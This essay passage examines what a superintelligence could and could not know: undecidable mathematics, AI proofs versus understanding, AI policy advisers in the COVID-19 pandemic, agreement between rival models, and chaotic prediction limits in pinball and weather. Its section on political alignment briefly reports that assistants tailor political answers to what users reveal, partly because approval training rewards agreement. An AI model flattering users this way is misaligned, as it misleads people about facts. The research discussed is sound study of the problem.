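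The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite collections. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number n pairs with the even number 2n. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor showed that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the points on a line. Any list of the points leaves some out, so there are more points than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no collection is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line.

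Mathematicians normally work from a standard list of axioms for set theory. In 1938 Gödel showed that, if these axioms are consistent, one can describe a universe of collections in which they all hold and the continuum hypothesis is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to build universes in which the axioms hold but the hypothesis is false, by adding a great many new points to the line. Anything that follows from the axioms must be true in every such universe, so neither the hypothesis nor its negation follows from them, and a sound checker would reject every attempted proof of either.

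A superintelligence could suggest a new axiom that decides the matter, but people would have to judge whether to accept it. Some set theorists hope for an axiom so natural and fruitful that nearly everyone would adopt it. Others think the different universes are equally legitimate, in which case there is nothing more to discover. This resembles the dispute about whether there is a fact about what Nadia ought to do with her field, and proving more theorems won't obviously end either argument.

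Independence has mattered less outside set theory and logic. The Riemann hypothesis, for instance, needed only Lean's three standard axioms. Proof length is a separate obstacle. Gödel's work implies that some short statements can be proved, but only with proofs too long for any physical computer to write out. A superintelligence could settle these only by adding stronger axioms that allow shorter proofs.

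### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about AI, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news account, their main argument is that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution of a famous problem usually meant that someone had found a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the conditions in which new ideas develop. They still expect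 that AI could strengthen real mathematical research.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of certain algebraic objects, the finite simple groups, though its proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. The biologist Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, thinks the medallists are right about the companies but adds that mathematicians haven't put understanding first either, since they have often neglected their students.

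Later events gave some support to both views. Experts understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they also worked out the ideas in an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full proof is much harder to understand. Five days after its release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than two hundred times shorter than the original, and it passed the same kinds of check. But Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

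The Riemann hypothesis is still settled despite the medallists' complaint, and mathematicians are justified in being confident that it is true. But they also wanted to know why it is true, and a certificate doesn't explain that.

### Questions without a checker

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Testability matters because a reliable checker can make even a poor solver useful. If an AI finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The checker can then identify a correct proof. Without a checker, an average of five of the fifty answers would still be right, but nobody would know which. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the wrong answers tend to be the same.

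A checker also helps in training, because developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever the checker accepts the result. Good reasoning learned this way may carry over to questions that nobody can check, but it is unclear how far.

Even in mathematics, long arguments easily go wrong when no machine has checked them. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Every term in that draft presumably has a far more exact meaning than "fair" or "best for the country", so we should expect at least as many hidden mistakes in a long argument about immigration policy, even one by a very capable AI, and we would be slower to find them.

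Still, many public disputes contain parts that people can check. Suppose a town assigns children to schools by asking parents to rank them. Whether parents can gain by lying about their preferences is a mathematical question. Economists have proved that they can't under one common procedure, as long as parents may rank as many schools as they like. A superintelligence could probably answer the same question for much messier procedures, with a proof that the town could check in Lean. Parents would still argue about whether a child who lives next door should get priority over one whose sister already goes there.

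## COVID-19: could trusted AI advisers have ended the policy disputes?

A proof checker could settle the mathematical part of a town's argument about school places, but most public questions have no checker. Carl Shulman thinks advanced AI would still help with many of them. In his July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI would bring expert knowledge to matters that people now treat as subjective judgement, such as social science, foreign affairs and the likely effects of a law. He thinks many disputes in these fields have a factual answer, but finding it takes a lot of work, and people with different interests give different accounts of it.

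Shulman expects AI advice to improve decisions without making the answers certain. Suppose the most reasonable view of a claim is that it is 70% likely to be true, but people who find it convenient act as though it were certainly true, and their opponents act as though it were certainly false. A calibrated adviser, one whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, would improve the decision if both sides trusted it. Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, where he thinks honest AI advice would have changed decisions at every stage.

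### The pandemic, step by step

Shulman estimates that COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion in damage, and he thinks spending $100 billion a year to prevent such a pandemic would have been worthwhile. If the yearly chance of one is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion a year. A programme that costs this much breaks even only if it removes the whole risk, or if it halves a yearly risk of 2%. This calculation was possible in 2015, because the 1918 flu had killed tens of millions of people and the SARS and MERS outbreaks had shown that coronaviruses were dangerous. But nobody could have known then that the next pandemic would come in 2020, or which measures would stop it. Shulman thinks the right spending would probably have prevented COVID-19, but this is a guess, because the spending never happened.

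The next step is detection. Shulman suggests that local officials in Wuhan may have kept bad news about the first patients from their superiors to protect their careers. He imagines AI systems that piece together scattered reports for China's leaders and estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Other AI advisers would tell local officials to raise the alarm, which would protect those officials from blame if the alarm proved false. A sensible adviser would not have been sure that a pandemic was coming, since most clusters of unexplained pneumonia do not become pandemics. But even a 2% chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $200 billion, which justifies an expensive response. It is much less clear whether stopping flights and tracing contacts would have contained the virus. Such measures had worked against SARS, but people can pass on COVID-19 before they feel ill, and nobody could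 be sure of that in the first weeks.

The delay in American testing is the strongest part of Shulman's case, because fixing the delay required hardly any foresight. By his account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, botched its own test and prevented anyone else from testing. The rule that held back other laboratories was actually the Food and Drug Administration's, and that agency relaxed it on 29 February 2020. People in the laboratories already knew that the test didn't work, but they needed someone who had both the authority to overrule the agencies and a reason to do it quickly. Shulman's AI adviser would have given the president that reason by showing him how an uncontrolled outbreak would hurt his chances of re-election.

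Operation Warp Speed was the Trump administration's programme to pay for mass production of vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. Shulman thinks it deserved at least ten times as much extra money. An example with invented figures shows how he could be right even though nobody knew which vaccine would succeed. An extra factory costs $2 billion, and its vaccine has a 30% chance of working. If it works, the country reopens a week earlier, which is worth $20 billion. The expected gain is 0.3 × $20 billion − $2 billion = $4 billion. But seven times out of ten, the vaccine fails and the official who signed the contract has to explain why $2 billion was wasted. Shulman believes that fear of this embarrassment kept the programme small. If everyone could see the AI's estimate, officials who ignored it would risk the blame instead. This argument could have been made in May 2020, but it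 looks stronger now because we know that several vaccines worked very well.

In a challenge trial, doctors vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Shulman thinks such trials would have brought vaccines forward by months. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020, and the first results from a large conventional trial came on 9 November. Shulman's AI adviser would have listed the likely delays in advance, such as quibbles over which version of the virus to use and committees that put off decisions over the weekend. People who know the institutions can predict such delays. The benefit was harder to predict, because challenge trials usually recruit young, healthy volunteers, and their results might not have held for the elderly. Whether doctors should infect volunteers with a disease that has no good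 treatment is also partly a question of values.

Most of this advice looks only weeks or months ahead and uses facts that somebody already had, so it doesn't contradict the sceptics, who say that no mind can foresee the long run. It also suggests that a lot of bad policy comes from fear of blame and slow committees. Shulman expects similar gains on school closures, but even a superintelligence looking back at the records of 2020 would have to guess what would have happened under the other policy.

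### Objections to the example

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said some people would object that Shulman treats social problems as though they were as easy to solve as problems in physics or chemistry. They would say that some things can't be known until somebody runs an experiment, however clever the adviser is. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, that we understand diseases and economies better than people did two hundred years ago, and that AI would multiply the effort that goes into such progress. His examples show that there is some room for skill, but not how much.

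A better reply is that part of the AI's advice would have been to run an experiment sooner, namely the challenge trial in Shulman's own example. Governments could also have learned a lot by randomly choosing which districts closed their schools, although infections cross district borders.

Wiblin also doubted that people would believe the adviser, however good its record. Shulman answered that it wouldn't need to convince everyone. Leaders would have AIs that their own allies had built or audited, and leaders want policies that turn out to be popular. If even 5% of voters switched parties because of the advice, politicians would have a strong reason to listen.

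Another objection was that politics is about power. The opposition party in 2020 might have asked its own advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman thinks most people would find that horrible, and that such sabotage benefits a party only when the public blames the wrong side. Voters with good advisers could find out who was responsible. This reply works only if voters in both parties accept the same account of who did what, so it depends on his answer about trust.

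Shulman expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse. Cheap AI labour could produce polished propaganda for views that hardly any expert will defend, and some people may choose an AI that protects their politics or religion from awkward facts. His best guess is that the good effects will outweigh the bad, with convergence on empirical truth "wherever it exists", meaning that independent reasoners arrive at the same answer as they learn more.

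### Would rival parties' AIs give the same answer?

To overcome distrust, he proposes that each side build its own adviser. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model to predict events accurately. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine a neural network's internal workings, to find what the model represents as true. People from every party, country and religion could do this, he told 80,000 Hours, and "their AIs will all give the same answer". He compares this to scientists of all religions accepting the same dates for the dinosaurs despite their conflicting creation stories. Voters who couldn't follow the technical work would still see that rivals had reached the same result.

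When evidence is thin, two careful reasoners may agree only if they started from similar assumptions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, made this precise by considering two people with a common prior, meaning that they held the same probabilities before either saw any private evidence. Each then learns different things and updates by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people haven't shared their evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

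Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann's paper shows. An outbreak began in one of four towns, A, B, C or D, each equally likely. Only A and D are ports, and Ada and Ben want to know whether the outbreak began in a port. Ada's evidence tells her whether it began in the north (A or B) or the south (C or D). Ben's evidence tells him only whether it began in D. The outbreak actually began in A.

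Ada can narrow it down to A or B, so her probability for a port is 1/2. Ben is left with A, B or C, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, yet the two still differ. Then Ben announces his 1/3, which tells Ada that he has ruled out D. If the outbreak had begun in C, Ada would now be certain that it hadn't begun in a port. She instead announces that her probability is still 1/2, so Ben rules out C and his rises to 1/2 too.

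The theorem assumes that the two people are honest, and that each knows how the other updates and what sort of evidence the other might have. Most importantly, it assumes they share a common prior. Aumann had doubts about that assumption, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He added that this wasn't conclusive, since they may suspect each other of biased reasoning.

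Another possible explanation is that reaching agreement would take too long. Aaronson expected to confirm this in *The Complexity of Agreement* but proved the opposite. Two reasoners with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. For agreement to within 10 percentage points, 1/ε² is 100, and for 1 point it is 10,000. The actual totals also depend on a constant and on how sure the reasoners want to be of success, but not on how much each reasoner knows.

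Aaronson concluded that the theorem's unrealistic assumption is the common prior. He points out that five-year-olds at Sunday school aren't updating a shared prior over all possible religions. He could find nothing in physics, biology or mathematics that would give every rational mind the same prior. He still thinks some priors are more rational than others, but he doubts that only one is rational.

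### Two advisers and a sceptical prior

Two AI advisers are trying to work out whether closing schools slowed an epidemic. Both start from even odds. The first has evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so its odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. The second has different evidence, which is twice as likely if the claim is false, so its odds become 1 to 2, or 33%. If they share their evidence and the two pieces are independent, each adviser can multiply the starting odds by both ratios: 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2. Both then have odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

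The second adviser might start from odds of 1 to 9, perhaps because its developers gave more weight to earlier epidemics in which closures did little. After pooling, its odds would be 1/9 × 4 × 1/2 = 2/9, a probability of about 18%.

| Adviser | Start | After its own evidence | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Second, with the same prior | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Second, with a sceptical prior | 10% | 5% | 18% |

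In the sceptical case, both advisers have seen all the evidence and neither has made an arithmetical mistake, but one gives the claim a 67% probability and the other 18%. More evidence would bring them closer together, but more discussion won't. If a later trial favoured the claim 1,000 to 1, the first adviser would move to 99.95% and the second to 99.6%. The fossil evidence for dinosaurs likewise outweighs almost any prior. Shulman grants that history offers few independent cases of events such as recessions, and where evidence is that scarce, differences in priors can last a long time.

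The advisers would also go wrong if they treated shared evidence as independent. If both got their 4 to 1 from the same newspaper report, the right answer is 80%, but counting the report twice would give 16 to 1, or 94%.

Reasoners with different priors can still agree if they are willing to change those priors. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a procedure in which they first find a common prior. The number of messages they exchange then grows with the number of possible states of the world, even if they have unlimited computing power. Fifty yes-or-no facts give 2⁵⁰ states, or about a quadrillion.

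Reasoners can also agree without being accurate. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Ada sees one and Ben sees the other, and both want to know whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of 50%, so they agree at once, although they could be certain if they told each other what they saw. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement makes both sides accurate. Roughly, what Ada knows must be less useful to someone who already knows what Ben knows than to someone who doesn't. The coins fail this condition because seeing one is useless without seeing the other.

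### Do today's rival models agree?

Today's AI models are only a loose test of Shulman's prediction, because their developers train them to be helpful and follow company policy as well as to predict. But the developers are real rivals, and researchers have asked models from different developers the same questions.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a July 2026 paper by the fact-checking company Lenz and academic co-authors, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI on 997 claims that people had recently asked the company to check. All the models had web search, and each had to rate every claim on a five-step scale from True to False. All five agreed on 37% of the claims, and on another 40% their verdicts were at most one step apart, as with True and Mostly True. On the remaining 23% the widest gap was two steps or more, including 3% where one model chose True and another chose False.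 Gaps of two steps or more were least common for claims about history, at 13%, and most common for claims about health, at 30%. When all five models were very confident, the rate fell to 3%.

One result in the Lenz study partly supports Shulman, who had hoped that conservatives would trust Grok. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, presents it as having different political biases from other chatbots. Grok gave the same verdict as Google's model on 76% of claims and the same as Anthropic's on 74%. Google's and Anthropic's models each agreed with Grok more often than with Perplexity's model. The study measured only agreement, because nobody had established the right answers.

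On the social network X, users can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that the two agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated in 2025 and gave opposite verdicts on 13.6%. Human fact-checkers weren't much more consistent, agreeing with each other 64% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones on posts from early 2026. These higher percentages leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the claims that Perplexity couldn't resolve, so they don't show that the models agree more than they did in 2025.

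Most models give very similar answers to political questions, which mix facts with values. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 19 leading models on a Swiss questionnaire that helps voters choose candidates. On average, two models gave the same answer 92.3% of the time, more often than two politicians from the same party do. The models differed more on 48 Swiss referendums. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sided with the popular result on 97.9% of them and Grok on 60.4%, largely because it voted no on almost everything. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models left of centre and the eighth, Grok, slightly to the right.

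A model's country of origin can matter too. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except the Chinese model DeepSeek agreed that China does not respect minority rights. All the models changed sides on at least one issue when the researchers reworded the question.

Even a single model could give a Democrat and a Republican different answers and leave each feeling confirmed in their views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that an assistant's political answers depend on what users reveal about themselves. One reason is that developers train models on human approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

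When models do agree, they may share a mistake. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested how well three models from rival developers could diagnose pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.77 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnosis that human reviewers had settled on. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise found that a Google model and an OpenAI model misjudged the same factual statements more often than chance would predict. Rival developers train their models on much of the same text, so three matching answers may be little better evidence than one.

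Longer reasoning doesn't clearly make AI models agree more. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models' verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.781 without it and 0.789 with it. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because moral verdicts aren't forecasts and a superintelligence would differ from today's models in more than thinking time.

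### Do people change their minds on AI advice?

Wiblin's worry that nobody would listen looks too pessimistic. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. In the control group, agreement with the belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% of people reversed their view. Another group first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. They argued back more, but their agreement still fell by an average of 0.86 points, and 22.1% reversed their view. The warning reduced the average fall in agreement by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

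Renault and colleagues found something similar in a study of 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. This suggests that a single official adviser for everyone would lose part of its audience, so Shulman's plan, in which each party has an adviser it trusts, may be better.

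A more serious problem is that people often listen to the wrong adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of the questions with an AI. In earlier conversations, some of the AIs had always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time. In a further experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

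Publishing an adviser's record may not be enough either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people given information about an AI's accuracy formed better beliefs about how accurate it was, but they moved towards its recommendations about as much as people who weren't given it.

In a pandemic, an AI adviser could forecast the next week's hospital admissions every week, and within two months the public would have a record to judge it by. That record would be good evidence about how reliable its forecast for the following month was, but much weaker evidence about its estimate of how many people would have died if the schools had stayed open, because nobody ever learns the true number.

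### Deaths and lost schooling

If Shulman's plan worked completely, rival advisers would agree and everyone would believe them. Suppose they forecast that closing a region's schools for a term would prevent 200 deaths, mostly among old people, and deprive 100,000 pupils of a term of normal lessons, which is 500 lost terms for each death prevented. Maria and Tom both accept the forecast but disagree about closing the schools. Maria thinks preventing a death is worth up to 300 lost terms, so she wants the schools open. Tom would accept up to 1,000, so he wants them closed.

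Whether they disagree depends on what the forecast happens to be:

| Deaths prevented by closing | Lost terms per death prevented | Maria (accepts up to 300) | Tom (accepts up to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | Open | Open |
| 200 | 500 | Open | Close |
| 1,000 | 100 | Close | Close |

If Maria and Tom were arguing because she had read that closing would prevent 50 deaths and he had read that it would prevent 1,000, a trusted forecast of either number would end the argument, even though their values differ. They would still disagree if the forecast were 200.

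A superintelligence might still find an option that neither Maria nor Tom had considered. Suppose that moving some lessons outdoors and closing only the most crowded schools would prevent 150 of the 200 deaths and lead to 10,000 lost terms. That is about 67 lost terms per death prevented, a rate Maria accepts. Tom would prefer this option to full closure, because preventing the other 50 deaths would mean another 90,000 lost terms, or 1,800 per death. They could then agree on the policy while still disagreeing about how many lost terms a life is worth.

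## Pinball and the weather: how far ahead any mind can predict

Maria and Tom had a forecast to argue from, but for some systems no adviser could give them a detailed forecast beyond a certain time. Heninger and Johnson based their reply to Laplace on chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Even a superintelligence that knew the laws of nature exactly would start from measurements with some error, and that error would eventually ruin the forecast. The prediction horizon is the time beyond which forecasts of a system are no better than its long-run averages.

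### Twelve bounces

Pinball is a good example because its physics is simple. In an idealized version, three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps of 5 cm between them. A tiny ball bounces among the disks without losing speed. It leaves each disk at the same angle it arrived at, so anyone with a ruler and compass could draw its path.

Now suppose the ball starts d centimetres to one side of the intended line. It hits the first disk at a different point, where the curved surface faces a slightly different direction. On a disk with a radius of 2 cm, that direction differs by at least d/2 radians (a radian is about 57 degrees). Reflection doubles this difference, so the actual and intended paths separate at an angle of at least d radians. After the ball crosses the 5 cm gap, the two paths are at least 5d centimetres apart. Each bounce therefore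 multiplies the error by five or more.

Twelve bounces multiply an error by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to 2.4 cm. A ball aimed at the centre of the next disk would then miss it completely.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any system whose errors grow at a steady exponential rate:

horizon = (1 / growth rate) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

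For this table the growth rate is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. With a tolerable error of 2 cm and an initial error of one atom's width, the horizon is 19.1 / 1.61 ≈ 11.9 bounces. Better measurement helps very little because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Measuring 100 times more precisely adds ln 100 / ln 5 ≈ 2.9 bounces, however good the measurement was before.

| Initial error | Size in metres | Horizon in bounces |
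|---|---|---|
| Width of a hair | 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 |
| Length of a small bacterium | 10⁻⁶ | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom | 10⁻¹⁰ | 11.9 |
| Rough quantum limit for a steel ball | 10⁻¹⁷ | 21.9 |

Physics allows far more precision than the width of an atom, which people who use this example sometimes treat as the limit. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can fix both the position and the speed of an object, but the limit is much less strict for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it is near 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and gravitational-wave detectors already register movements smaller than that. But improving precision by this factor of ten million lets us predict only ten more bounces.

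Outside disturbances would probably spoil the forecast sooner. *The Structure of Opacity* cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that the gravity of people standing near a table of ideal billiard balls makes the balls' motion uncertain after six or seven collisions. In a box of gas, the pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe has the same effect after about fifty molecular collisions. A forecaster would need to measure the surroundings as precisely as the table.

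A superintelligence could design better cameras and rounder disks, and it would beat us at predicting the eighth bounce. After thirty bounces, it could only give probabilities for where the ball will be, although these could be perfectly calibrated.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere is chaotic too, and meteorologists have long believed that detailed forecasts fail after about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, so they grew about sevenfold in two weeks.

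If errors always doubled every five days, there would be no fixed limit, because halving the initial error would always add another five days to the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather is harder to predict than this. Small features of the weather, such as a gust or a single cloud, change much faster than large ones, such as a storm system. Errors in the small features therefore grow faster, and they soon spread to larger ones.

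An example with invented figures shows why this creates a fixed limit. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from weather patterns 1,000 km across to patterns twice that size, four days to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km, two days from 250 km to 500 km, and so on. If the first errors are only 250 km across, they take 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 days to reach 2,000 km. Measuring down to 125 km adds one day, and measuring down to 62.5 km adds half a day. The total never reaches 16 days, however small the first error is.

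Scientists call this the "real" butterfly effect to distinguish it from the chaos of the pinball table, where a hundredfold improvement in precision always lets you predict three more bounces. In Lorenz's atmosphere, each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, a criticism he later accepted. More realistic models give a somewhat later limit. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states. After about 17 days at middle latitudes, and more than 20 in the tropics, the weather in the two runs was no more alike than on two random days. These figures describe the models, and the real atmosphere may differ.

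### What AI forecasters have gained

Weather forecasts have improved a lot within this limit. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an American Economic Association article, reports that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. Heninger and Johnson note that the improvement looks linear over time. They guess that computing power has grown exponentially while each further day has become exponentially harder to forecast, as we would expect from the horizon formula.

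AI has recently sped this up for hurricanes. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on its WeatherNext model. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind spread are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Such a gain usually takes about ten years. During the 2025 season, the model helped the US National Hurricane Center warn early that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

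The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* reports that, by the centre's own assessment, the AI model "slightly outperformed" the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks 12 to 72 hours ahead that season. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Lowry (2026) found it ahead of the official track forecasts again in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in the 2026 season up to early September.

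This is good evidence that humans had not extracted everything useful from the available data. The developers trained the model on global weather records and nearly 5,000 past storms, and most of that information was already available to other forecasters. The model also produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm, so it can estimate the chance of rare events such as sudden strengthening. Later versions may also benefit from fresher data, since the model in *WeatherNext 3* takes in the latest satellite images directly and can start a new forecast every hour.

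None of this shows that anyone can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead. Gaining an extra day at a range of three days is a big improvement, but the forecast was still far from its limit.

### Does the limit lie further out?

Vonich and Hakim used an AI model to look for a later limit. They gave GraphCast, an earlier weather model from Google DeepMind, the best available estimate of the atmosphere's state on a date in 2020, ran a forecast, and compared it with the weather that followed. Then they traced the errors back through the neural network, found small changes to the starting state that would have reduced those errors, and repeated the process.

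The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, but across 732 starting times they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

The researchers already knew what the weather had done. In pinball terms, they watched the whole game and then worked out how someone should have described the launch. This kind of fitting can match anything if it has enough adjustable numbers, but the starting state contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it had to match, so the fit isn't trivial.

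The changes helped a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less. At four days they cut its error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted input, which explains some of the gap. But if the changes had only corrected mistakes in the description of the atmosphere, they should have helped both models by similar amounts, so the rest of the gap suggests that many of the changes compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in advance.

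They suspect that small-scale errors affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. AI weather models don't show the real butterfly effect, though this may not be evidence for that view. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales, but that the models missed the rapid early growth of very small errors.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. Developers train these models on coarse data, usually snapshots six to 24 hours apart, which leave out the small, fast features where errors grow quickest. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed something like a butterfly effect, and its forecasts were useful for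 only 2.0 days. Some of that decline may instead come from the one-hour version feeding its own output back into itself 24 times as often.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be nearly impossible, for the same reason that nobody can tell from a cup of milky coffee where the milk went in. Yet one network recovered past weather usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its counterpart that predicted future weather. The networks had evidently learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. So if a network's forecast barely changes when someone slightly alters the starting state, that is poor evidence that the real weather would barely change.

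The two-week limit is less certain than textbooks once suggested, and a superintelligence with much better instruments might forecast large weather patterns a month ahead. It probably couldn't do the same for a particular thunderstorm, which is too small to appear on GraphCast's grid.

### Why climate is easier to predict than weather

Scientists can't forecast the weather three weeks ahead, but they can still make forecasts of the climate decades ahead because the climate is an average. Suppose July afternoons in a town average 26°C, and single days typically differ from this by 4°C. Nobody can say whether 14 July next year will be closer to 22°C or 30°C. But 30 Julys contain 930 days, and their average would typically differ from 26°C by only 4/√930 ≈ 0.13°C if the days were independent. Hot days tend to follow hot days, so the real figure is larger, but it is still far below 4°C.

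Averages also depend on different causes. Tomorrow's weather depends on where the clouds are today, but the average temperature in July depends on sunlight, the oceans and the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. These change slowly, and small errors in measuring them stay small. Similarly, nobody knows which disk the pinball will hit on its fiftieth bounce, but if it stays among the three disks for long enough, it should hit each about a third of the time.

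Heninger and Johnson point out that this doesn't always work. Some chaotic systems can settle into more than one long-run pattern, and a tiny difference at the start may decide which. Others have averages that drift unpredictably. Climate forecasts are also much better for the whole planet than for a single valley. Any forecast for 2080 also requires predicting how much fuel people will burn.

### Computations without a shortcut

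Without perfect measurements, a forecaster can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Even perfect measurements wouldn't help much if the prediction required a long computation with no shortcut, a problem computer scientists call computational irreducibility.

Take a row of squares, each black or white, and draw new rows underneath by a fixed rule. Under one rule, a square is black if exactly one of the two squares diagonally above it is black. This rule has a shortcut, so you can find the colour of a square 1,024 rows down without drawing the rows in between. It is black if exactly one of two squares in the first row is black, the one 1,024 places to the left and the one 1,024 places to the right.

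Under a slightly different rule, a square is black if the square above and to its left is black, or if at least one of the other two squares above it is black, but not if both conditions hold. The pattern looks random, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, believes there is no comparable shortcut. If he is right, a superintelligence would have to fill in the rows one by one too.

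A superintelligence that couldn't skip the steps of a calculation could still work through them very fast. Google DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so a forecaster doesn't need to skip steps to finish before the weather arrives. Irreducibility becomes a serious barrier when there is too much detail to compute. The atmosphere has around 10⁴⁴ molecules, and following each of them is far beyond any computer anyone could plausibly build.

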